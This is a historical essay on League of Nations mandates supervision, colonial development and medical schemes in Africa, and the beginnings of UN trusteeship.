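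Under Article 22 of the League Covenant, the rulers kept the land but gave up the right to annex it. The United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* describes the inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" and entrusts their "tutelage" to "advanced nations". It omits the right of appeal that Smuts had proposed. The Allied governments, not the League, decided who received each territory, and mostly gave it to the country whose army was already there.

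Article 22 sorted the fourteen territories into three groups, which became known as classes A, B and C.

| Class | Territories | Mandatory powers | What Article 22 promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq; Palestine with Transjordan; Syria with Lebanon | Britain, France | Provisional recognition as independent nations, with advice and assistance until they could stand alone |
| B | Tanganyika; Ruanda-Urundi; two parts each of Togoland and the Cameroons | Britain, France, Belgium | Freedom of conscience, bans on abuses such as the slave trade, no military bases, and equal trade for League members |
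| C | South West Africa; Western Samoa; New Guinea; Nauru; the North Pacific islands | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Japan (Nauru jointly under Britain, Australia and New Zealand) | The same safeguards for the inhabitants, but rule under the mandatory power's own laws, as part of its territory |

Only the class A peoples were promised independence, and no date was set for it. The reasons for putting a territory in class C included its small size, sparse population and distance from "the centres of civilization", none of which shows that its people could not govern themselves. South West Africa was sparsely populated partly because German troops had killed tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people there between 1904 and 1908.

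Under Article 22, the wishes of the class A communities were also to be "a principal consideration" in choosing their mandatory power. An American commission toured Syria in the summer of 1919 and found that most people wanted independence. It also found that they strongly opposed France if they had to accept a mandatory power, but the Allies gave France the mandate anyway.

### A year of supervision

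The League Council was a small executive body whose permanent members included Britain, France and Japan. In August 1920 it decided that its supervision of the mandates would cover whether a mandatory power had used its authority well and in the interests of the people, as well as whether it had kept within its legal powers.

Each government with a mandate wrote an annual report based on a questionnaire from the Commission and attached its new laws. The Commission's members divided the topics among themselves. Lugard, who became the British member in 1923, covered the liquor trade. League staff gave the members newspaper articles and parliamentary debates. The government's accredited representative then came to Geneva to answer questions. After he left, the Commission wrote its observations, and he could add comments. Both went to the Council, which usually asked the government to follow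 the Commission's recommendations. The League published the annual reports, the observations and the minutes.

The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923) shows how limited this supervision could be. That summer the Commission held thirty-three meetings in three weeks and dealt with eleven territories. The Belgian report on Ruanda-Urundi, a country of several million people, reached Geneva on 2 July. The Commission looked at it on 24 July and spent its meeting of 30 July questioning the Belgian representative. It praised the report as clear and concise and asked for a map in the next year's report.

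The Council appointed the commission's members for their expertise, and most had to come from countries without mandates. None could hold a post that made them directly dependent on a government. This rule excluded serving officials but not retired ones, and five of the first nine members had been colonial governors, ministers or senior officials. They knew which questions to ask, but most of them also believed in colonial rule.

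Under rules the Council adopted in January 1923, the inhabitants could send petitions, but only through the government they were complaining about, which could attach its own comments. The Commission rejected petitions that were anonymous, repeated an earlier one, concerned something a local court could decide, or conflicted with the mandate itself. Because of this last rule, people under a French mandate could complain that France governed them badly but could not ask the League to make France leave. Anker's history defends the procedure as a way to avoid lessening the authority of the mandatory powers.

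The Commission never inspected a mandated territory and could not hear petitioners in person. In 1926 it asked the Council whether it might hear them in exceptional cases, and circulated a longer questionnaire. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, objected that the Commission was trying to involve itself in the details of government. All the mandatory powers opposed hearings, and in March 1927 the Council refused to allow them.

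The Commission could not impose penalties. It advised the League's Council, which normally acted by unanimous vote, and a mandatory power had a seat there whenever the Council discussed its territory. Another League member could sue a mandatory power at the Permanent Court in The Hague, but the territory's inhabitants could not. Nobody had settled whether the League could take a mandate away. In 1923 the Commission worried mainly that investors might think the League could. It asked whether the League could announce that a new mandatory power would be responsible for the old one's loan guarantees and contracts in the "very remote contingency" of a transfer.

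### The Bondelswarts, 1922

The Bondelswarts were a Nama people in the south of South West Africa who lived by herding, hunting and working for white farmers. South Africa, whose prime minister was now Smuts, the deviser of the mandates plan, administered the territory. In 1921 its administration sharply raised the tax on dogs, which the Bondelswarts used for hunting and guarding stock. One dog now cost £1 a year, about what many farm workers earned in a month, and each extra dog cost more. In April 1922 Abraham Morris, who had led the Bondelswarts in an earlier war against the Germans, returned from South Africa without a permit, bringing a few armed men. The police tried to arrest him, but the Bondelswarts' leader, Jacobus Christian, would not hand him over. The administrator, Gijsbert Hofmeyr, led nearly 400 men against them and called in two aircraft, which bombed and machine-gunned their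 camp. About a hundred Bondelswarts died, including women and children.

The League discussed the killings because Dantès Bellegarde, Haiti's delegate, denounced them in its Assembly that September. South Africa promised an inquiry. According to *South-West Africa* (1923), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post, the inquiry found that the Bondelswarts had fought because they wrongly believed the administration meant to destroy them, and that the administration should have warned them and called on them to surrender before bombing them. The belief was reasonable, given what the Germans had done to the Nama less than twenty years earlier.

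Gordon's *High Treason* (2022) lists the official accounts that followed, from Hofmeyr's own report to the debates in Geneva, and contrasts these inquiries with Christian's trial. The Commission worked from documents supplied by the South African government and questioned its high commissioner in London, Edgar Walton. No Bondelswarts spoke to the Commission. Lugard drafted some of the questions for Walton. The Bodleian Libraries' *South West Africa continued, 1923-1932*, a catalogue of Lugard's papers, lists these questions beside an unsigned petition to the League's secretary-general. If the original was also unsigned, the Commission had to reject it under the rules, though people in a territory whose government had just bombed its subjects had good reason not to sign.

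The Commission learned much about the dog tax, low wages and distrust that had led to the fighting, and it criticized the administration for them. Its members could not agree on a verdict about the attack itself. The Italian chairman, Alberto Theodoli, added his own statement that South Africa had governed in the colonists' interests and that the Africans' interests should come first. The Council took note in December 1923 and hoped to hear of improvements.

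Hofmeyr kept his post until 1926, and in 1924 he went to Geneva to answer questions about the territory. But South Africa acted differently in April 1925, when the Basters of Rehoboth, a self-governing community of mixed descent, defied the administration. Troops surrounded their town, aircraft flew overhead, and the Basters were called on to surrender, which they did without any deaths. The criticism in Geneva may have contributed to this change, although South Africa's own inquiry had given the same advice about warnings, and South African newspapers and opposition politicians had also attacked the government over the bombing.

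### Damascus, 1925

The French in Syria faced a much larger revolt. It started in July 1925 among the Druze, a religious community in the southern mountains. A French captain, Gabriel Carbillet, had imposed forced labour and collective fines there in the name of progress, and Druze leaders had asked for another governor. The high commissioner, General Maurice Sarrail, invited some of them to Damascus to talk and then arrested them. When rebels entered Damascus in October, French guns and aircraft bombarded the city for about two days. French officials admitted to about 150 deaths, while the city counted more than 1,400.

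France recalled Sarrail on 30 October, several months before the Commission discussed the revolt. Foreign press reports, protests from foreign consuls and Sarrail's many enemies in French politics had been enough to bring about his recall.

The Commission held a special session on Syria in Rome in February and March 1926. France's annual report for 1924 had given little sign that a revolt was coming, and members complained that it had left them poorly informed. Syrian exiles, some of whom had an office in Geneva, sent petitions and lobbied members privately, which gave the Commission another version of events. The French representative, Robert de Caix, admitted serious mistakes in the Druze country. In its report, the Commission criticized Carbillet's methods and the frequent changes in French policy. But it accepted that a mandatory power could use force against a revolt, did not condemn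 the bombardment, and refused to consider the petitioners' main demand, an end to the mandate. It urged Syrians to cooperate with France.

In May 1926, about two months after the session in Rome, French forces bombarded the Maydan, a southern quarter of Damascus, and killed hundreds more people. France had defeated the revolt by the following year. Its reports to Geneva became fuller, and in 1928 it allowed Syria an elected assembly. The high commissioner soon suspended the assembly because it refused to remove articles in its draft constitution that conflicted with the mandate. French troops did not leave until 1946.

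### The Samoan petitions, 1928

Western Samoa is a better test of the petition procedure than either of the other cases, because Samoans used the procedure as the League intended. New Zealand had governed the islands since 1914. In 1918 its officials let a ship carrying influenza land at Apia, and more than a fifth of the population died. A later administrator, George Richardson, tried to reorganize villages and land holding. When chiefs resisted, he banished them or took away their titles. From 1926 a movement called the Mau responded with boycotts and refused to pay taxes.

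In 1927 New Zealand's parliament passed a law that let Samoa's administrator deport troublemakers of European status. *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods*, by Newton Rowe, a former official in the islands, lists the first three men deported: O. F. Nelson, a half-Samoan merchant and the senior elected member of the Legislative Council; the editor of a newspaper friendly to the Mau; and another leading merchant. New Zealand also appointed a royal commission, which largely cleared the country's own administration.

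Nearly 8,000 Samoans signed a petition to the League, in a country of about 40,000 people. It went through the New Zealand government, as the rules required. The Evening Post's *Samoan Petition* (1928) reports that it had reached Geneva by 25 May, for a meeting opening on 12 June. Nelson, Rowe and the Anti-Slavery Society in London also sent petitions. Nelson went to Geneva to speak in support of his petition, but the Commission could not hear him. It heard Richardson, the administrator he was complaining about, and New Zealand's high commissioner in London.

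The Commission reported that it had made a "detailed study" of the royal commission's findings and the petitions. It found no proof that New Zealand had broken the mandate, and it condemned Nelson and his associates for stirring up an impressionable people, mainly, it thought, for their own interests. Nelson, a trader, did have interests at stake, since Richardson had been helping Samoans sell their copra without going through merchants like him. But Nelson's interests do not explain why so many other Samoans signed a petition. Later in 1928, a New Zealand inquiry found serious faults in the administration's staff and finances, which the Commission had not discovered.

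Nothing improved for the Mau after the petition. In December 1929 New Zealand police in Apia fired on a procession and killed as many as eleven people, including one of the highest-ranking chiefs, Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III, who was calling for peace. New Zealanders later elected a Labour government, which made peace with the Mau in 1936 and let Nelson come home. Samoans had no vote in that election. In 2002 New Zealand apologized for the influenza, the banishments and the shootings.

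### Iraq's release, 1932

The Commission supported the rulers of Syria and Samoa when people there asked to be rid of them. It was reluctant to agree when Britain wanted to leave Iraq. Britain had installed a king, Faisal, in 1921 and governed through treaties with him. In November 1929 it announced that it would propose Iraq for League membership in 1932, which would end the mandate.

No colonial power had ever had to satisfy an outside body that a people was ready, and no rules existed for deciding. The Council asked the Commission for some, and in 1931 it adopted five conditions. The territory had to have:

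1. a settled government, able to run the essential public services;
2. the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
3. the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory;
4. enough money to meet the ordinary needs of government;
5. laws and courts that gave equal and regular justice to all.

The new state also had to guarantee the rights of minorities, foreigners and creditors. These conditions formed a published standard of readiness, judged by an outside body, which Mill had never provided. But the commission could not visit Iraq, so nearly all of its evidence came from Britain, which wanted Iraq to be found ready.

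Britain's reasons had little to do with the five conditions. Iraq was expensive to hold, nationalists there opposed the mandate, and British newspapers had campaigned for years to get out. A 1930 treaty already secured most of what Britain needed. It let Britain keep two air bases and move troops through the country for twenty-five years, and a British-led company held the main oil concession. The Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932* outlines the historian Susan Pedersen's argument that independence also freed Britain from the League's irritating scrutiny. The British had something to gain from a finding that their wards were ready, like the American officials who declared Native landowners competent so that settlers could buy their land. Many Iraqis did want independence, however.

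Commission members doubted whether Iraq met the second condition if it needed British aircraft to defend itself, and worried more about the third and fifth. Kurds had petitioned against rule from Baghdad, as had the Assyrians, Christians who had fled Turkey during the war. Britain had recruited many Assyrian men into its forces in Iraq, which made other Iraqis distrust them. The high commissioner, Francis Humphrys, assured the Commission that Iraqis were exceptionally tolerant. If Iraq proved unworthy of this confidence, he said, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government". The Commission agreed to the release largely because of this statement.

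Iraq signed a declaration guaranteeing minority rights and joined the League on 3 October 1932. It was the only one of the fourteen mandated territories to become independent under League supervision. History Today's *Creating Iraq’s Military State* argues that British bases and the Anglo-Iraqi treaty kept the country dependent on Britain.

In August 1933, after fighting broke out between Assyrians and Iraqi troops on the Syrian border, the army killed several hundred unarmed Assyrians at the village of Simele. British officials estimated about 600 deaths across the district, and Assyrian accounts give several thousand. The general in charge became a national hero. The Commission no longer had authority over Iraq, and nobody held Britain to the moral responsibility it had accepted. The Council set up a committee to find the Assyrians another home, and several thousand eventually moved to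 French-ruled Syria.

A longer mandate might not have protected them, since British rule had helped cause the hostility towards them. But the Commission's members had raised the danger to minorities two years earlier and accepted a promise instead of evidence.

### Palestine's two obligations

The Palestine mandate required Britain to help establish a Jewish national home, develop self-governing institutions and protect the civil and religious rights of all the inhabitants. It set no end date and did not rank these duties. In 1922 Arabs made up nearly nine-tenths of the population, and an elected government with real power would almost certainly have stopped Jewish immigration. Britain therefore could not carry out the first two duties together, and it never created a national legislature.

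The mandate itself required a national home, so the Commission could not uphold Arab petitions against it. The Commission was unusually strict with Britain when Britain tried to restrict the national home. In 1939, after an Arab revolt, Britain proposed to limit Jewish immigration and create an independent state within ten years. All seven members present agreed that this departed from the way Britain and the League had always interpreted the mandate, and four thought it violated the mandate. War broke out before the Council could rule. Britain eventually passed the problem to the United Nations and left in May 1948, with Palestine at war.

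### Did the Commission restrain anyone?

Michael Callahan, who has written two books on the African mandates, argues that the system did restrain Britain and France. He finds that they treated the mandates as international obligations, and that officials in London and Paris rejected some policies because they would have breached those obligations. The Commission's records partly support him. In 1923 it unanimously told the mandatory powers that they could not recruit soldiers from a mandate for service elsewhere, except under a special provision in two French mandates. When South Africa claimed sovereignty over South West Africa, the Council rejected the claim. The British foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, told Parliament in 1930 that the Council had unanimously held that sovereignty "in the traditional sense" did not belong to the mandatory power (Hansard, 1930). That ruling became important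 after 1945, when South Africa tried again to absorb the territory.

The evidence that life in the mandates differed from life in the colonies is weaker. In 1931 Britain gave up a plan to merge Tanganyika with Kenya and Uganda. Callahan attributes this partly to the mandate, but many Africans and Indians also opposed the plan, and it would have cost money. Belgium joined the administration of Ruanda-Urundi to that of the Congo in 1925, and the Commission allowed this.

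Pedersen, in *The Guardians* (2015), concludes that the powers governed their mandates much as they governed their other colonies, and that they differed mainly in how they talked about them. She thinks the talk was important because governments had to defend their conduct in public, in terms of the people's welfare, and the published minutes gave their critics material. According to a Times Higher Education review of the book, she argues that this made "imperial governance more burdensome" and led officials to ask whether direct rule was worth the trouble. Her account fits the British decision to leave Iraq, and it fits Damascus and South West Africa, where governments replaced a general or changed their tactics after public criticism. It fits Samoa less well. Publicity hurt the petitioners there, because New Zealand could now quote an international body that had called their leader a self-interested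 agitator.

The legal scholar Antony Anghie is more critical. In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), he argues that the mandates turned the old division between civilized and uncivilized peoples into a scale of development, with the European state at the top. He adds that supervision gave experts much information about how to manage peoples considered backward and draw them into the world economy, and that the sovereignty these peoples eventually received was inferior. The three classes in Article 22 are good evidence for the first claim, and Iraq's bases and oil concession are good evidence for the last. His reading explains the quarrel of 1926 less well, because the mandatory powers had no need to fight so hard to keep the questionnaire short and the petitioners out of the room if supervision mainly helped them to rule.

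## Colonial development and medical schemes in Africa

Between the wars, empires increasingly defended their rule by pointing to development projects such as dams, plantations and clinics. Governments that held League of Nations mandates had to report on the welfare of the people there, so they needed improvements to describe. Engineers, agronomists and doctors now supplied the superior knowledge that was supposed to justify trusteeship. They often set targets in acres, tons or infection rates, so later researchers can check how much they knew by comparing the targets with the results.

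### The Tanganyika groundnut scheme, 1946–51

Early in 1946 Frank Samuel, who managed a trading subsidiary of the margarine maker Unilever, flew over Tanganyika and saw miles of bush. Britain was rationing fats, and he proposed that the state clear the bush and grow groundnuts (peanuts) for their oil. The government sent out three men under John Wakefield, a former director of agriculture in the territory. In nine weeks they travelled 10,000 miles by air and 3,000 by road and rail, and they proposed a bigger plan than Samuel's. *Environment, Memory, and the Groundnut Scheme* (Esselborn, 2013) describes a plan for 107 farms of 30,000 acres each, or 3.21 million acres, about the area of Connecticut. Three-quarters of the land was in Tanganyika. Wakefield's team expected to spend £24 million and to harvest at least 600,000 tons a year.

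The Cabinet approved the plan in January 1947, a month after Tanganyika had passed from mandate to United Nations trusteeship. Britain was to consume the whole harvest. In their white paper, ministers promised Africans railways, clinics, skilled jobs and trade unions, but thought Africans would benefit most in the long term from an "ocular demonstration" of modern farming. When African workers went on strike in 1947, the authorities broke the strike by force.

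Work started at Kongwa, a dry plateau in central Tanganyika that local people knew as the country of perpetual drought. The governor had advised against it. The village's only rain gauge belonged to a mission station and had seven years of readings. Records for the wider province suggested a drought about one year in seven. If droughts occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one during the plan's six years is 1 − (6/7)⁶, or about 60 per cent. Esselborn finds that Wakefield's team seem to have relied mainly on what they saw from the air and on digging up a fortieth of an acre of groundnuts in an African farmer's field.

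A pilot farm could have tested most of the plan's assumptions in a season or two by measuring rainfall, yields and the wear on ploughs. The planners left it out because they were in a hurry, and they argued that they would learn nothing about so large an operation from a small trial. They were right that a small plot could not test a port or a railway.

| | Planned in 1946–47 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
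| Rain at Kongwa | Enough for groundnuts | Drought ruined much of the 1949 crop |
| Soil | Fit for large machines | It baked hard after the rains and wore out ploughshares in five hours |
| Tractors | Second-hand machines would clear hundreds of thousands of acres a year | In March 1948, 81 of Kongwa's 289 heavy tractors were fit for work |
| Yield per acre | 750 lb | About 540 lb in 1948 |
| Capital cost per acre | About £7 10s. | About £75, on the managers' estimate of 1949 |

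Ministers had thought their yield estimate was cautious. Wakefield's team had expected 850 lb an acre, and according to Hansard (1950) the government reduced this by 100 lb for safety.

In 1947 the managers cleared about a twentieth of the land they had planned to. They planted some 7,500 acres, more than half of it open grassland that needed almost no clearing. By March 1949 they had cleared about 50,000 acres of the 600,000 planned. About half the crop was now sunflowers. These suited newly cleared land, but some employees called them "political sunflower" because they raised the total acreage sown. On 11 March the Minister of Food, John Strachey, told the Cabinet of an encouraging report on the crops (*The First Year's Work of the Overseas Food Corporation*, 1949). Almost no useful rain fell at Kongwa after 10 March. A newspaper report that May, NZPA's *Ground-nut Scheme*, put the likely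 harvest at about 2,000 tons of groundnuts instead of 56,000.

That autumn the managers of the Overseas Food Corporation, the state company in charge, admitted privately in their *Memorandum on East African Groundnut Scheme* that their new estimates "inevitably" called into question "the whole basis of the Scheme". They now expected to spend £45 million on 600,000 acres. In November Strachey conceded in the Cabinet paper *The East African Groundnuts Scheme* (1949) that commercial considerations alone could not justify continuing, but he recommended it anyway. He argued that closing down would lose £30 million and damage the prestige of public enterprise. Esselborn adds that Strachey and the managers were by then trying to hide the extent of the trouble until after the general election of February 1950.

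Parliament's control of money ended the scheme. The Corporation was about to exceed the £55 million borrowing limit in the law that set it up. A working party that visited Kongwa in the summer of 1950 recommended giving up large-scale mechanized groundnuts. In February 1951 Strachey's successor, Maurice Webb, asked the Commons to approve a much smaller experimental project, because the original plans had "proved to be beyond attainment" (Hansard's *Overseas Resources Development Bill*). The government wrote off nearly £36 million. The managers had cleared less than 7 per cent of the planned area and harvested fewer groundnuts than they had imported as seed. By 1955 almost nine-tenths of the cleared land was out of cultivation.

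British taxpayers bore most of the financial loss. The effects on Tanganyikans varied by region, and Esselborn describes a disagreement between two historians about them. Gregory Maddox argues that wage work at Kongwa drew Gogo men away from their fields and worsened local famines in 1947 and 1949–50. Matteo Rizzo finds that farmers in the south took jobs on the scheme when their harvests failed and left when they could, which made their food supply more secure. Both may be right, since the south had better rain.

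### The Office du Niger

France's largest farming scheme in West Africa grew out of a wartime shortage of cotton. In 1919–20 Émile Bélime, an engineer who knew British irrigation in India, surveyed the inland delta of the Niger, in what is now Mali, and judged the river's flood ideal for irrigated cotton. According to Marchal (1974), in *L'Office du Niger*, Bélime's 1929 plan aimed for 960,000 hectares of cotton and rice and 300,000 settlers. Few people lived in the delta, and cotton trials had gone badly. Critics in the French parliament objected to the cost and the shortage of workers, according to Frey (2017) in *Doctrines and Practices of Agrarian Development*. But during the Depression politicians wanted cotton from inside the empire, and in 1932 they created a public agency, the Office du Niger, with Bélime as director.

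Much of the labour was forced from the beginning. A 1926 decree let colonial governments use part of the annual military draft on public works. *African Military Labour and the Building of the Office du Niger Installations* (Echenberg and Filipovich, 2009) finds that only the French Soudan, now Mali, took full advantage of it. Officials had expected free land and tax exemptions to attract voluntary settlers. When few came, local administrators became what *Destined to Fail* (Filipovich, 2001) calls Bélime's recruiting agents. They told chiefs to choose families, many of them from the crowded Yatenga region in present-day Burkina Faso.

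Frey writes that hardly any of the 28,000 settlers of 1945 had come voluntarily. Marchal reports that compulsion later became unnecessary because settlers visiting home persuaded others to join them. But he relied on the recollections of farmers still living there in 1971, and those who hated the place had probably left long before.

Settlers had to grow cotton, sell their crops to the Office at its own price, pay it for water and maintain its canals. At first they had no wells or clinics, and many fell ill. A French visitor in the late 1930s thought their working conditions amounted to slavery. By 1945 the Office had prepared some 25,000 hectares, less than 3 per cent of the target, and the colonial ministry privately judged the scheme a complete failure. Frey thinks France had by then spent too much to consider closing it. In 1970 the Office had 32,000 settlers, about a tenth of the planned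 number, and had prepared about 56,000 hectares, a third of which lay unused. The following season it stopped growing cotton, the crop France had built it to produce.

The settlers could not remove Bélime, but they could refuse to work, damage equipment and run away. After the Second World War, some of them told a French parliamentary commission that they lived like "goats tethered to a stake". France abolished forced labour in its colonies in 1946, and many settlers left in those years. Officials had to bargain with the rest to keep them.

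Monica van Beusekom traces this bargaining in *Negotiating Development* (2002). Agronomists wanted small plots, which families would manure and work intensively. Farmers had more land than labour, so they preferred to spread their work over larger areas. They also planted food crops outside the official fields and sold rice to private traders. Officials gradually accepted larger holdings and less demanding rotations. Settlers also altered the heavy ploughs that were destroying the thin topsoil. Marchal concludes that the plan did not create a new kind of farmer, and that the experience of settlement forced the planners to revise it.

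In the 1980s Mali's government gave up its monopoly on buying the rice, and foreign donors helped repair the canals. Rice yields more than doubled. The land could evidently grow a good crop other than cotton, but for half a century the farmers had had little reason to produce more for the Office du Niger.

### Sleeping sickness and the injection campaigns

Doctors had a stronger case than planners for overriding people's wishes. Tsetse flies spread sleeping sickness from person to person, so one untreated patient endangers the neighbours. The parasite eventually invades the brain, and the disease is almost always fatal without treatment. An epidemic in Uganda killed at least a quarter of a million people in the first two decades of the twentieth century.

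In French Cameroon, a League mandate, the army doctor Eugène Jamot organized mobile teams in the 1920s to find and treat every case of sleeping sickness. Chiefs and soldiers assembled whole villages, and people who stayed away risked punishment. Assistants felt each person's neck for swollen glands, examined blood under a microscope and took spinal fluid from those who seemed infected. They wrote the diagnosis on the patient's chest, and other assistants gave the injections. The drugs contained arsenic and could cause blindness. Around 1930, at Bafia, a doctor in Jamot's service prescribed excessive doses, and hundreds of patients went blind.

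The campaigns against sleeping sickness nevertheless saved many lives. In parts of Cameroon, Jamot's teams had found more than half the population infected, and by the 1950s new cases there were rare. The World Health Organization puts reported cases in all of Africa at fewer than 5,000 a year in the mid-1960s. After independence, governments let the screening lapse, and by 1998 the figure had risen to nearly 40,000. The fall and later rise in cases are good evidence that finding and treating patients worked, though epidemics also fade for other reasons and wars made the resurgence worse.

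The case for compulsion was much weaker when doctors began injecting healthy people. In the 1940s colonial doctors came to believe that a single injection of Lomidine, a brand of the drug pentamidine, would protect a person for six months or more. Health services across Africa gave millions of these injections. The historian Guillaume Lachenal reconstructs the campaigns in *The Lomidine Files* (2017). The injections were painful, and some people fainted or developed abscesses. In several places bacteria contaminated the solution and caused gangrene, and dozens of people died. The worst of these accidents happened in 1954 near Yokadouma, in south-eastern Cameroon.

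Doctors judged Lomidine by comparing infection rates before and after a campaign, usually without an untreated control group. Later research undermined their belief that the drug protected healthy individuals for months. Infection rates probably fell because it cured people in the early stages of the disease whom the examiners had missed. That helped the village as a whole, but most of those injected were not infected, and they risked gangrene for personal protection that the drug did not reliably give.

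### Medical mistrust today

Lowes and Montero, the economists who studied the rubber concessions, also examined what these campaigns did to trust. For *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (2021), they digitized French records of campaigns between 1921 and 1956 in what are now Cameroon, Chad, Gabon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. They counted the years in which teams had visited each area and compared this with recent health surveys:

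outcome = constant + v × years of visits + geographic and historical controls + error

In areas that the medical campaigns had visited for more years, children had received fewer vaccines and adults more often refused a free blood test offered by survey workers. Each difference was several percentage points. Most people everywhere agreed to the test, so the campaigns did not turn whole regions against medicine. But a gap of that size matters for diseases such as measles, which spread unless nearly everyone is vaccinated.

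Jamot's successors went where they expected to find the disease, and those places may already have differed from others. Lowes and Montero therefore also used differences in how well the soil suits cassava compared with millet, which help to predict where the teams went. This works only if the choice of crop affects vaccination solely through the teams' visits and not, for example, through income, and nobody can fully prove that.

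World Bank health projects also got lower ratings in areas that had seen more campaigns, but the bank's other projects did not. This makes mistrust a more likely explanation than poverty or bad government, which should have lowered the ratings of road and school projects too.

### Scott's high modernism and the example of Gezira

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott thinks the worst disasters of this kind need four things together. Officials make land and people "legible" by arranging them so that someone in an office can count and compare them. They have a "high-modernist" faith that science can redesign the whole of social life. They have the power to force the design on people, and civil society is too weak to resist. Scott argues that such plans fail because they leave out local practical knowledge, such as a farmer's sense of which field floods.

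The Office du Niger fits this description closely, while the groundnut scheme fits only half of it. Its planners drew vast uniform fields and ignored what people at Kongwa knew about rain. Most of its workers, however, came for wages and could leave, and in some months more than 60 per cent did. Tanganyikans had no elected representatives who could object, but the British press and Parliament objected loudly. The groundnut scheme lasted four years. The Office du Niger ran for decades after its own ministry had judged it a failure.

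Gezira, the British cotton scheme that Bélime took as his model, is harder for Scott to explain. It lies on a flat clay plain between the Blue and White Niles in Sudan, and its canals and rectangular fields were about as legible as farmland can be. The government forced landowners to lease it their land at a fixed rent, and inspectors told tenants when to sow. Yet the scheme, which covered about 300,000 acres when the Sennar dam opened in 1925, grew to some two million and outlasted British rule by decades.

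The British had tested irrigated cotton first, using pumped water at Tayiba from 1911. Landowners had first claim to the tenancies. A tenant received 40 per cent of the proceeds from his cotton and kept all his sorghum. When disease and falling prices struck in the early 1930s, many tenants went into debt but still had food. In 1946 they refused to sow cotton until the government paid them the earnings it had withheld, and they won much of what they demanded. Bélime copied the canals and the cotton, but he had no comparable trial results, and his settlers got much worse terms.

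Gezira's success had drawbacks for the people who worked there. The sociologist Tony Barnett argued in *Gezira: An Illusion of Development* (1977) that it tied tenants to cotton and to officials' decisions, and that tenants in turn depended on poorly paid migrants to pick the crop. But its survival suggests that uniform fields and central planning do not ruin a scheme by themselves, and trials and a share of the proceeds for tenants may matter more.

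### Did the planners fail from ignorance?

Helen Tilley's *Africa as a Living Laboratory* (2011) shows that many colonial experts recognized the value of local knowledge, though Scott's account can leave the opposite impression. She describes British scientists between the wars who studied African farming and healing with respect and criticized official policy. The ecologist Colin Trapnell, for instance, recorded how farmers in Northern Rhodesia used wild plants to judge the soil, and found sound reasons for methods that officials considered wasteful.

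Some of this research was directly relevant to the groundnut scheme. Geoffrey Milne, a soil scientist working in Tanganyika, had shown by the mid-1930s that East African soils change in a regular sequence from the top of a slope to the bottom, often within a few hundred yards, so a field of 30,000 acres was bound to contain many kinds of soil. Esselborn reports that Colonial Office agronomists warned in 1946 that large uniform blocks of land would be almost impossible to find. The government had given the scheme to the Ministry of Food because it thought the Colonial Office too cautious.

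Webb told the Commons in 1951 that nobody in the early debates had called the scheme unworkable. That may be true of the debates, but Westcott, in *Imperialism and development*, finds that politics drove it forward despite "the gravest doubts of agriculturalists and economists". Still, some of what the planners needed to know was not yet known. Wakefield had eighteen years' experience in Tanganyika and many agricultural experts welcomed his plan, but nobody anywhere had cleared African bush on that scale. Doctors in the 1940s likewise had no reference to tell them how long Lomidine lasted in the body.

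Ignorance explains the first bad season or the first mistaken injections better than it explains why officials carried on. By 1949 the groundnut managers had the results of two harvests and a set of accounts. Bélime's superiors had seen poor cotton yields from the beginning, and doctors in Cameroon had seen people die. Tanganyika's governor and the Colonial Office agronomists could advise against the groundnut scheme but not stop it, and settlers on the Niger had no recourse except to run away. The British Parliament could stop the groundnut scheme, and did, but its debates were mostly about British money. The borrowing limit would not have protected the Gogo if the losses had fallen on them instead.

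The Lomidine campaigns come closest to showing the effects of power apart from those of knowledge, because the same doctors gave the same drug to French citizens and to Africans. Lachenal found that they asked French citizens to sign a consent form before the injection but injected Africans without asking, sometimes by force.

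## Readiness for independence under United Nations trusteeship

Tanganyikans could not vote down the groundnut scheme, but they could complain about their rulers to the United Nations. Tanganyika was by then a trust territory, one of eleven that the UN supervised after 1945. Britain governed it as the administering authority and had promised to lead its people towards self-government or independence. The League of Nations had judged a people's readiness for independence only once, when Britain wanted to leave Iraq, whereas governments at the UN argued about readiness every year.

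### What the UN Charter added to League supervision

*Chapter XI* of the United Nations Charter (1945) required every member that ruled a colony to recognize the inhabitants' interests as "paramount" and to accept a "sacred trust" to promote their well-being. These members had to send the UN figures on economic, social and educational conditions, but did not have to report on politics. *Chapter XII* created stricter supervision for trust territories and made "self-government or independence" a goal for all of them. The League of Nations had promised independence only to the class A mandates.

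A government could place any of its colonies under this system, but none did so voluntarily. According to Harold Jacobson's *Trusteeship*, India proposed in 1947 that the General Assembly express the hope that governments would do so, but lost the vote. Ten of the eleven trust territories were former mandates, and the other, Somaliland, was a colony that Italy had lost in the war. South Africa refused to place South West Africa under the system.

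| Trust territory | Administering authority | How trusteeship ended |
|---|---|---|
| British Togoland | Britain | Joined the Gold Coast in independent Ghana, 1957 |
| French Cameroun | France | Independence as Cameroon, January 1960 |
| French Togoland | France | Independence as Togo, April 1960 |
| Somaliland | Italy | Independence and union with British Somaliland, July 1960 |
| British Cameroons | Britain | The north joined Nigeria and the south joined Cameroon, 1961 |
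| Tanganyika | Britain | Independence, December 1961 |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | Independence, January 1962 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | Independence as Rwanda and Burundi, July 1962 |
| Nauru | Australia, with Britain and New Zealand | Independence, 1968 |
| New Guinea | Australia | Independence with Papua, 1975 |
| Pacific Islands | United States | Division into four parts, 1986–94 |

Chapter XIII of the UN Charter set up a Trusteeship Council to replace the Permanent Mandates Commission. Its members were governments, half of which administered trust territories. The Council sent missions to each territory about every three years. People could send petitions straight to the UN, and some could speak there in person. Jacobson writes that this allowed much more contact with the territories than the League had managed, and that the contact contributed greatly to the system's effectiveness.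 He also reports the complaint that the Council was too "political" compared with the Commission's experts in Geneva. Most of those experts, however, had believed in colonial rule, while Council members such as India and Syria had recently escaped it.

In 1928 O. F. Nelson went to Geneva to support the Samoans' petition, but the Commission could not hear him. Julius Nyerere, the president of the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), was able to address the UN Trusteeship Council in New York, first in March 1955. The Council's *Examination of the annual report of the Administering Authority* records him two years later at the same table as the British representative, with Syria's delegate asking whether he thought the government was financing a rival party. But the Council, like the Commission, could only make recommendations.

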